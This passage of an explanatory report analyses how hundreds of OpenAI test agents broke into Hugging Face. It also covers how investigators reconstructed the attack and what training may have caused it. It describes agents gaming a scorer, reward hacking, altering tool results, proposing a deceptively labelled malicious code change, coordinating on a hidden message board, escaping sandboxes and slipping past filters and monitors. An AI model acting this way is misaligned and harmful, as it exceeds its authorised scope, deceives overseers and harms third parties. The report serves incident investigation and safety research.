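Hugging Face's first notice described "an autonomous AI agent system" that worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Its July timeline also refers to "the agent". In late July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) described two agents, apparently because OpenAI had named two models. But one model can run as many separate agents at once. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who could read OpenAI's transcripts, estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

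A victim could easily miss this because many of the agents worked through the same sandbox and shared the same stolen credentials, so commands from different agents could look like one attacker changing its approach. Other agents' failed attempts may account for some of the "decoy activity" mentioned in Hugging Face's first notice, a phrase that suggests an attacker trying to mislead the defenders. An action every 11 seconds is quick for one attacker but slow for several hundred, which is another reason to think that the recovered record is incomplete.

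The agents' reasons were harder still to recover. The 16 July notice didn't give any. The July timeline says that, "as far as we were able to infer", the agents had worked out that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions and had gone to steal them. By then Hugging Face knew that the agents came from an ExploitGym test, and OpenAI had contributed to its account, so the explanation didn't come from Hugging Face's logs alone.

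Hugging Face identified only five datasets in which the agents had accessed customer content, and the datasets' names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Outsiders could examine other traces, because the agents had stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer that SC World also published, draws on 510 files from two of these repositories. The files cover about eight and a half hours from the evening of 11 July. One tool searched a whole group of servers for terms connected with the benchmark, and the stolen material included an AI agent's notes and transcript from an earlier security test.

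But HiddenLayer also found tools that went well beyond a search for test answers, including some that listed everything in a cloud account and searched stored copies of disks. It concluded that nothing in the files themselves distinguished this toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims. The link to the test is convincing, but the files don't show the reason for everything the agents did.

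Even the agent's more restrained actions can be interpreted in different ways. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in "dry run" mode, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that the agent wasn't trying to break things. The dry runs are good evidence that those requests did no damage, but a dry run also reveals whether an account has permission for the action, so an attacker planning real damage might use one first.

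Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than steal the answers. Either aim could have led them to the same five datasets, so Hugging Face had little chance of telling which one they had.

### What the damage contributed

An automated monitoring system at Hugging Face, which used a language model to sort through security alerts, connected several signals and flagged the compromise. noze reports that several layers of the company's defences had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had prioritised them enough or put them together in time. The agents didn't wipe a database, and nobody discovered the attack by noticing that something was missing, so the damage was less visible than at PocketOS.

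Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it had to investigate, because somebody had its credentials and it needed to know which ones. It rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Unlike Anthropic when users complained about Claude in 2025, Hugging Face had no doubt that something was wrong.

The damage also helped investigators decide what to check. They could compare published software with the versions Hugging Face had meant to release, look for changes to the database, and use network records to see whether large amounts of data had left. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but that the agents still opened one secret file containing 136 keys. OpenAI's records later showed that the agents had also run code on 41 of the dataset-processing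 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The reliability of these checks depends on the records behind them. As Dubach warns, finding no bulk extraction in the logs doesn't prove that no data was taken. The wording of the results can also mislead. noze reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches in its source code, but OpenAI's report describes agents that changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which never reached a release. Hugging Face knew about the proposal, so it probably meant that no unauthorised change remained. A customer who read only that finding wouldn't learn that agents had altered the code.

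The stolen credentials were the most useful evidence for identifying the operator. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's logs covered different machines, so each company knew only part of what had happened. A credential is a unique string of characters, so staff at the two companies could compare their findings without first agreeing on a timeline, the number of agents or a motive. If the agents had only read public pages on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had no stolen credentials to report.

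## What 1,300 transcripts did and did not show investigators

Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. At the end of July, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research institute that tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

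From the full records, the three investigators learned how many agents had taken part in the attack and, with less certainty, why. The job was still not easy, because there was far more material than three people could read. They gave most of the reading to a model that had itself taken part in the attack.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI (2026) announced the review on 29 July, in an update to its first statement about the break-in. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the company's premises, over three visits that ended on 16 August. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

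The agreement did not cover the extent of the damage, so the researchers relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for the technical details of the break-in. It also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But it limited them to thirty direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in their private report. They had to paraphrase the rest, and outsiders can't look up the context of the quotes or the paraphrases.

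The researchers also disclose that they knew their report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing it. They stand by their conclusions. The concern may have softened some of the wording, but it is less likely to have changed the counts.

### How many agents took part

The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the internal service they used to install software. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files.

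About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The first number is easier to check because a simple text search finds the board's address in 1,196 transcripts. For the second, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and judge whether each agent had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for instance by looking for exposed passwords. A stricter definition of joining the attack would give a lower count. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

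The transcripts also help explain why Hugging Face recovered about half as many actions from 12 July as from 11 July. A large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The eleven agents that had done most to organise the attack had all stopped by early that morning, a day before Hugging Face cut off the rest. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but they don't know what. Someone with only Hugging Face's server logs might have concluded that its defences were starting to work, or that the attacker had found what it wanted.

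### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In the test, each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, because the flaw didn't actually give access to the flag. The transcripts and messages show how this led to Hugging Face:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
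| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on what became the main message board |
| Over the next few hours | Agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | The agent that started the board found a restricted dataset of earlier test runs on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials |
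| 10 July, about 09:40 | Another agent found working credentials on the internet and shared them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal data it should have kept private, and others began to join in |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |

According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents discovered the universal cheat within four hours. They could then have submitted their calculated flags, but they had concluded from the published paper about the test that the scorer would also check their transcripts. They expected it to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped that records of earlier runs on Hugging Face would help.

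They were wrong about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have got full marks with the flags they already had. Several hundred agents therefore broke into another company partly because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark their work, and nobody could have learned this from a list of their commands.

OpenAI gives a different motive in its technical report, published the same day. It says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the break-in as an attempt to steal those solutions. According to the website Agentpedia, OpenAI had said much the same in its first statement in July. Hugging Face's logs are consistent with either motive, so the evidence to decide between them has to come from the transcripts and messages.

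To compare the motives, the researchers had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
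| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30. Nearly all the agents being studied had some interest in both, so the two reports differ less than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications carefully. If the analysis agents wrongly put 15 of the 100 under the scorer instead of under solutions, the correct counts would be about equal.

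A better argument for the scorer doesn't depend on those counts. The agents already had the flags. A stolen solution could still have helped an agent that needed to show it had used the right flaw, but many of these agents had concluded that no solution existed for theirs. Their messages also show that they had been working on ways to fool the scorer for more than a day before the break-in.

The messages explain other actions that would look worse in a server log. One of the main organisers asked other agents to list every route out of Hugging Face's network. A security analyst would normally take this as preparation to attack more companies. The organiser's stated aim was narrower. It wanted to find out whether the network might connect to the programs in the test, so that the agents could swap them for easier ones. The agents found no such connection, and the organiser seemed to lose interest.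 That aim may explain some of the tools that HiddenLayer thought went beyond a search for test answers.

### What the agents considered but didn't do

A log of commands can't include an action that an agent considered but rejected. One agent found that it could send email from a machine the group had broken into, and it considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the board first, and another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning tricking a person into giving access. The agents never sent the email, but they continued hacking.

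Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers also searched for agents that had thought about alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which tried to. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it.

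The commands alone would show an investigator only that no agent raised an alarm. The agents' reasoning is more useful for preventing a similar attack, because it suggests that a few might have used an obvious reporting channel if they had been given one, but that it would have had little effect on the other several hundred.

Written reasoning can leave out things that influenced a model, so it doesn't prove motive. But these agents wrote their reasoning as they worked, and it matches the messages they sent and most of what they did next. That makes it more convincing than the Replit agent's later claim that it had panicked.

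A replay would be a stronger test. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, agents that know the scorer won't read their transcripts should submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone. OpenAI could try this in a sealed copy of the test. But the researchers couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use it either.

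Investigators would also struggle to choose a decisive step to replay. Correcting one step would probably have fixed the theatre refunds, but correcting one agent here might have changed little. If the first agent had never started the main message board, others might have gathered on another that had been running for about five hours. If the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials had missed them, another might have found them later, since several were looking. With hundreds of agents working in parallel, investigators may learn more from the conditions that all the agents shared.

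### A hundred years of reading

Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts were "often many millions of tokens" long. OpenAI removed some of the exact figures, so the time needed to read them depends on an assumption about the average length. Suppose it was 3 million tokens, that a token is three-quarters of a word, and that a person reads 250 words a minute:

- One transcript has 2.25 million words, which takes 9,000 minutes, or 150 hours, to read.
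- All 1,300 transcripts take 195,000 hours.
- At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 98 years.

If the transcripts averaged 1 million tokens each, one person would need about 33 years to read them all once. At an average of 10 million, it would take about 325 years. These estimates assume the reading speed of ordinary prose. The transcripts were slower to read because they consisted largely of code, command output and clipped notes that made little sense without context.

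The agents produced all of this in about six days. If the three researchers had each read for twelve hours a day during their six days at OpenAI, they would have finished less than one and a half transcripts.

The message board was more manageable, with about 63,000 messages besides the files. At half a minute each, one person could read them in 525 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. But many messages were strings of abbreviations and names run together, and the researchers found them hard to interpret without the transcripts of the agents that had written or read them.

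A model can read much faster. On the first visit, OpenAI let the researchers process 40 million tokens a minute, and by the third it had raised the limit to 400 million. At that rate, a model could in theory read the whole set in about ten minutes. The $400,000 of free use came to roughly $300 per transcript and paid for many separate readings.

OpenAI had an even bigger task. It reviewed millions of training and testing runs to see how its models' behaviour had developed, so it must have relied on automated reading too.

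### What the analysis agents got wrong

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly all the analysis. On their last visit they ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other analysis agents then studied the highest-rated passages and a random sample, and wrote up their conclusions. The researchers read some of the original passages themselves, but they often had to rely on one copy of the model to summarise what another copy had selected.

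The analysis agents' summaries ran to well over a thousand pages, which would take more than 33 hours to read at 500 words a page. They were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the researchers had no time to read and use much of the agents' output.

Some of the mistakes were simple. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A person who has reason to suspect errors like these can catch them by checking the data.

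Misleading summaries are harder to catch. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first one might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A spot check might not reveal the problem, because the events described did take place.

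The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that this made the attackers' reasoning seem more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. It could also affect the findings about motive, which depend heavily on the agents' own descriptions of what they were doing.

The researchers couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately deceived them either. It had powered some of the attacking agents, which had cooperated in activity they recognized as outside their task. The researchers thought that reading about this cooperation might even make the model more inclined to protect other agents. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. A model from another developer could have repeated the most important searches. OpenAI could perhaps have run an open-weight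 model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

Wijk and colleagues reply that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had, and the amount of reading involved supports this. They also believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, and they are less sure of their conclusions about this incident than they would be about a simpler one.

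Their reply justifies using analysis agents, but people still need to check the most important results, and some of that checking would take little time. A person might need half an hour to find and read the passage in which an agent decided to join the attack. At that rate, checking all 100 agents in the motive table would take 50 hours, or about 17 hours for each of the three researchers. With one more visit, they could probably have confirmed or corrected the finding on which their report and OpenAI's differ.

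### What was missing from the transcripts

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so the researchers had to estimate when the actions in between took place. They found points where the time happened to appear, for example in a command's output, and spread the other actions evenly between them. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and tried to predict them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test mostly covered stretches with many known times, where prediction was easiest.

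A 12-second error doesn't matter for most of the story. But Hugging Face recovered an action every 11 seconds on the busiest day, so the estimates can't reliably show which of two agents acted first when they acted only seconds apart. Hugging Face had far less information about the agents but better evidence of when things happened.

Most of the transcripts also had gaps. An agent's software environment sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of its transcript. The researchers estimate that these resets erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity. Some transcripts also ended too early, and some agents exchanged files or messages outside the main board.

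To find out how much they were missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the action that posted each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found only an agent that had probably written the message, or the script that posted it. It found no source for the last one.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that claim, because with 99 successes out of 100 the true figure could plausibly be as low as 94.6%. The check would also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board. Still, it is good evidence that no large group of agents was missing from the transcripts.

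A similar check ten days earlier had given a much worse result. Until the third visit, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 were about the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them a much fuller set.

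The researchers discovered that most of the activity was missing from the 285 transcripts by comparing them with a second record, the message board. The transcripts alone would not have shown this, since each one described a single agent's run. In most of the smaller incidents, the user had only one log and no way to measure what was missing from it.

### Whether the transcripts were accurate

In small tests, about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had altered. The researchers discovered this only on their third pass through the transcripts, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the later search missed at least one known case.

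OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the researchers. But Wijk and colleagues guess that if OpenAI had used a model to check how agents got their flags, that model would have read transcripts like theirs. Neither report resolves this. The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before the two came out on the same day, and they had agreed not to check its claims.

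The alterations the researchers found were obvious and changed little in the account of the attack. As far as the researchers could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. If some agents had gone much further, the researchers would have expected to see some intermediate cases, and they saw none. That argument is sensible, but they accept that more careful alterations would be harder to find and that they may have missed some.

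Gupta made his mistake by guessing at what his Gemini CLI log left out, but an altered result can mislead even an investigator who reads the log correctly and doesn't guess.

Hugging Face's server logs help here because an agent that changes its own transcript at OpenAI doesn't change them. But they cover only what reached Hugging Face, and the agents did much of their work inside OpenAI's systems. For that work, the researchers mainly checked the transcripts against the message board, where they saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored it.

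## From the agents' actions to a cause in training

The transcripts showed fairly well what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of copies of a model would break into another company rather than give up on a test. To find out why, someone had to examine how OpenAI had trained the model in the months before, and OpenAI held the training records.

OpenAI published its own analysis on 26 August 2026, in its technical report on the incident. The company reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from its millions of earlier runs and found training tasks that had rewarded agents for breaking out of the limits set for them. This makes training a likely cause, though OpenAI hasn't yet run the experiment that would confirm it.

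### How training can reward a break-in

OpenAI trains agents much as it trained GPT-4o, using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader scores only the result, a forbidden method that produces the right result scores as high as a legitimate one.

In one of OpenAI's tasks, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to the place where the original was stored. It used this to read the original and copy it into its answer, and the grader rewarded it.

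In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, and used them to change the time directly. It got a reward for this too.

The second task probably taught the model worse behaviour, because it had no permitted solution. Suppose an agent attempts such a task 100 times. In 95 attempts it tries the buttons provided, fails and scores nothing. In the other five it takes over the machine and gets full marks. All of the reward goes to the five break-ins, so training pushes the model towards breaking in. If the site had offered a way to set the time, honest attempts would have earned rewards as well. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks but can't ensure that every problem in such large training runs has a proper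 solution.

The message board seems to have a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to exchange messages through an official tool. In some training tasks where that tool was switched off, agents left notes in shared storage, often as reminders to themselves, and other agents found the notes and realised they were not alone. Some then traded answers by hiding them in web addresses. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database left a note in Artifactory, the internal software service, asking others to upload the file. The model behind most of the July attack was in training while agents had this earlier board and could reach the internet through Artifactory. Its copies may therefore have been repeating something that had worked before, and nobody could have learned that from the July transcripts alone.

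### Why the rise during training isn't proof

OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the main model. Most of the cheating was milder than a break-in, with agents finding answers on public websites or in a project's saved history. In one of the runs, agents also probed their surroundings increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

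The rewards could have caused that pattern by teaching agents to cheat. But a model also becomes more capable as it trains, and a more capable model will find more security holes even if it is no more willing to use them. OpenAI could test these explanations by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the faulty tasks and one without. If both copies probed their surroundings equally often, the faulty tasks couldn't be the main cause.

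OpenAI's evidence about goblins was stronger in this respect, because it had measured how often a particular reward favoured them. For the break-ins, OpenAI gives examples of cheating that was rewarded, but no comparable figure for how often this happened.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the rewards turned the breakout into a learned habit. OpenAI writes more cautiously that such rewards "can reinforce" the behaviour, and that practice with improvised channels "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. The cautious version fits the evidence better. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, media reports suggest that somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to an incident like this. If so, the warning deserves some weight, because whoever gave it couldn't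 have tailored the explanation to an incident that hadn't happened yet.

### The 198 unsolved tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's many attempts no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them (22%). But according to OpenAI's analysis, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Suppose the agents discussed 100 different tasks in all:

| | Tasks in the test | Tasks discussed | Share discussed |
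|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 198 | 93 | 47% |
| Solved at least once | 700 | 7 | 1% |

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. The total of 100 is invented, but any other total gives the same ratio. Because the share is rounded, its true value could be anywhere from 92.5% to 93.5%, which puts the ratio between about 44 and 51.

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size. The board probably didn't make the tasks unsolvable, for instance by distracting the agents, because models had failed at them across many separate attempts. So the difficulty of a task almost certainly had something to do with whether agents discussed it.

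It is less clear what the connection was. OpenAI says that agents got stuck, started probing their surroundings for another way to finish, and found the board. But agents with hard tasks also tend to work longer, which gives them more time to come across a message board for any reason. And an agent with an easy task might have read the board without mentioning its own work. The figure counts tasks that came up in discussion, so it can't show how many agents with solvable tasks read the board or joined the attack.

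TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who said that setting the models roughly 200 impossible tasks had "essentially triggered" the incident. He may be right, but a model can respond to an impossible task by reporting that it can't be done, and the 47-fold ratio doesn't explain why these agents so seldom did. Deleting the 198 tasks would remove one occasion for hacking but might not change the agents' tendency to hack. OpenAI could find out by running the agents in a sealed copy of the test without those tasks, then again with the tasks restored and a simple way to report that one is impossible.

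OpenAI's finding about reasoning effort is closer to an experimental result. The company set how many tokens each agent could use for reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow, and agents with larger allowances were more likely to join the message board. Since the agents didn't choose their own allowances, this is good evidence that more effort led to more participation, provided OpenAI set similar tasks at each level. Agents might have used the extra reasoning to justify breaking the rules, or they might simply have run long enough to find the board.

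### Testing a fix

OpenAI also checked whether the agents would behave better in a different setup. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Research models usually get short, general instructions. When OpenAI gave a model the system prompt and scaffolding from one of its products, the rate fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. OpenAI attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup in one part of its report and to the Codex setup in another, so it may have tested both.

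This is better evidence for judging a fix than the 47-fold ratio, because OpenAI changed a condition and measured the result. Evidently, the model's tendency to break in depends a good deal on the instructions and software around it. That is encouraging for customers, because their agents normally run with such instructions.

But the model may have kept the habit and had fewer chances to show it, as when OpenAI told Codex to stop mentioning goblins. The prompt and the scaffolding also changed together, so we can't tell from the result which of them helped. OpenAI wrote that the tendency "can drop" by this much, which sounds more like a best case than an average. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped running the model that led the attack, so it may have had to test another model.

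A low rate for single agents could still be too high for a large group. Suppose half the agents would compromise infrastructure under the short instructions, and the longer instructions cut that share to 0.5%. Among 1,200 agents, about six would still do it. If OpenAI tested its agents one at a time, it measured how often an agent starts an attack, but not how readily others follow, as hundreds did in July.

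The fix is also awkward to apply in the test where the failure happened. OpenAI had switched off safeguards during ExploitGym to measure the most its models could do. If the product's instructions make a model hold back, using them in that test would spoil the measurement.

OpenAI can change the habit itself only by changing the training. Its August plan included reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour and fixed thresholds for intervening in a training run when such behaviour appears. These measures directly address the suspected cause, but the report describes them as work under way and gives no results. If the reward models penalise only the cheating they can detect, training may favour cheating that is harder to detect.

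Anthropic used replay to get a clearer answer about a different incident, which Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In July 2026, its model Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic later restarted the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the reruns, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

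Every model faced the same situation, so the impossible or frustrating parts of the task can't account for the difference. Something in Mythos 5 itself must explain much of it. However, the other models were continuing a transcript Mythos 5 had written, and might have been less likely to carry on with a plan they hadn't made. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no part in the test. The model often acknowledged the possible harm and continued, so ignorance is a poor explanation, although it frequently treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning.

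Replay of this kind can locate the cause in the model, but not in a particular part of its training.

### The investigation METR proposed

On 28 July, about two weeks before Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt finished their work at OpenAI, METR had described what a full inquiry would involve, according to its list of publications. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to log serious misbehaviour by agents systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

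The August investigation answered only some of the questions METR had listed, and OpenAI answered some of the others itself:

| METR's question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, in what conditions, and how did their reasoning develop? | Covered | Covered |
| Did agents deceive people or work together? | Covered | Covered |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Outside the agreed questions | No test reported |
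| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Outside the agreed questions | Examples of rewarded cheating; a rise during training |
| Would the planned fixes deal with the cause? | Outside the agreed questions | Preliminary tests of product instructions |

METR wrote that answering all of these questions would require outside researchers to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with a model to see how often similar behaviour had occurred before. The most thorough investigation would include ablations of the training data. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

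The August investigation was one of the narrower kind. In a passage that beSpacific (2026) reposted, the three researchers say they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and that the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set those limits. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months in less depth.

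The account of what went wrong in training comes from OpenAI, which did the training. It had some reason to be candid, and its admission that it had rewarded its agents for breaking the rules is hardly flattering. But it also had reason to present the result as unusual. It called the July attack "an outlier scenario" caused by a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Outsiders can't check whether the training records support that description. If the attack needed this unlikely combination, OpenAI can prevent another by keeping those conditions apart. But if training taught the model to get round obstacles generally, the behaviour should turn up elsewhere.

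### Did the lesson hold?

It recurred in a milder form within a month. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI contained the incident, paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

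OpenAI may still have diagnosed the July attack correctly. If training had taught its models to look for ways out, any model trained before the remedies took effect would probably still do so. The goblins reappeared in GPT-5.5 for much the same reason. The September incident fits the training explanation rather well, but it fits the idea of a rare combination less well because nobody has reported that it involved hundreds of agents or a message board.

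The September incident counts against the remedies OpenAI had in place by then. In August the company had promised tighter limits on internet access, and within four weeks a model found a gap in them. OpenAI responded better this time, catching the problem inside its own systems. It had needed a week and another company's evidence to connect its agents with the earlier attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal story of 28 September, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests worked, since OpenAI found the fault before customers could. But either OpenAI hadn't applied the new training methods to this model or the methods hadn't worked well enough, and it's unclear from the reports which.

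To find out whether the remedies work, OpenAI would have to compare how often models trained with and without them exceed their limits, given the same tasks and opportunities. A count of incidents doesn't provide that comparison. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number makes July look less like an outlier, but it comes from a broad review of past activity, so many of the cases may predate the remedies, and some may be minor.

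During the pause OpenAI worked mainly on containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company moved its training and testing into an offline environment and had its strongest models try to escape. They partly succeeded. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, got out of their sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Because OpenAI had asked them to do this, the exercise tested their ability to escape, not their inclination to. The company says it repaired the weaknesses and found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used without its monitors detecting them.

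Better containment may help with the cause as well as the symptoms. An agent that can't reach the internet during training can't be rewarded for reaching it. But both rewarded break-ins described earlier happened on machines inside the training environment, so cutting off the internet would not have prevented them. To stop rewarding break-ins like these, OpenAI has to find the faulty tasks or recognise the cheating.

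OpenAI depends on its monitors to detect misbehaviour. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several vulnerabilities in those monitors during a pilot review earlier in the year, The Straits Times reports. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. Until somebody does, a fall in recorded misbehaviour could mean that the models are behaving better or that the monitors are missing more.

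In November OpenAI agreed to admit four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is to monitor training runs and investigate unwanted behaviour by examining the models' internal workings, so this arrangement comes closer to covering training than the August one did. Mother Jones is sceptical in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the limits it lists come largely from the announcements themselves. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and it must approve the models and documents that Transluce sees. METR had argued in October that assessors should ideally have the same access as an employee studying the same question, including to the training code. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive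 than METR had proposed.

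## Incidents that were logged but not noticed

Most of the failures described so far were discovered because somebody saw the damage, complained or followed up an alert. But an agent can also break into another organisation's computer system and go unnoticed for months, even though it leaves a complete transcript of the attack. In several cases in 2026, neither the developer that held the transcript nor the organisation the agent attacked knew about the break-in.

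Most of the dates come from two first-hand accounts, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth incident to the company's first three. The break-in at Hugging Face is included for comparison.

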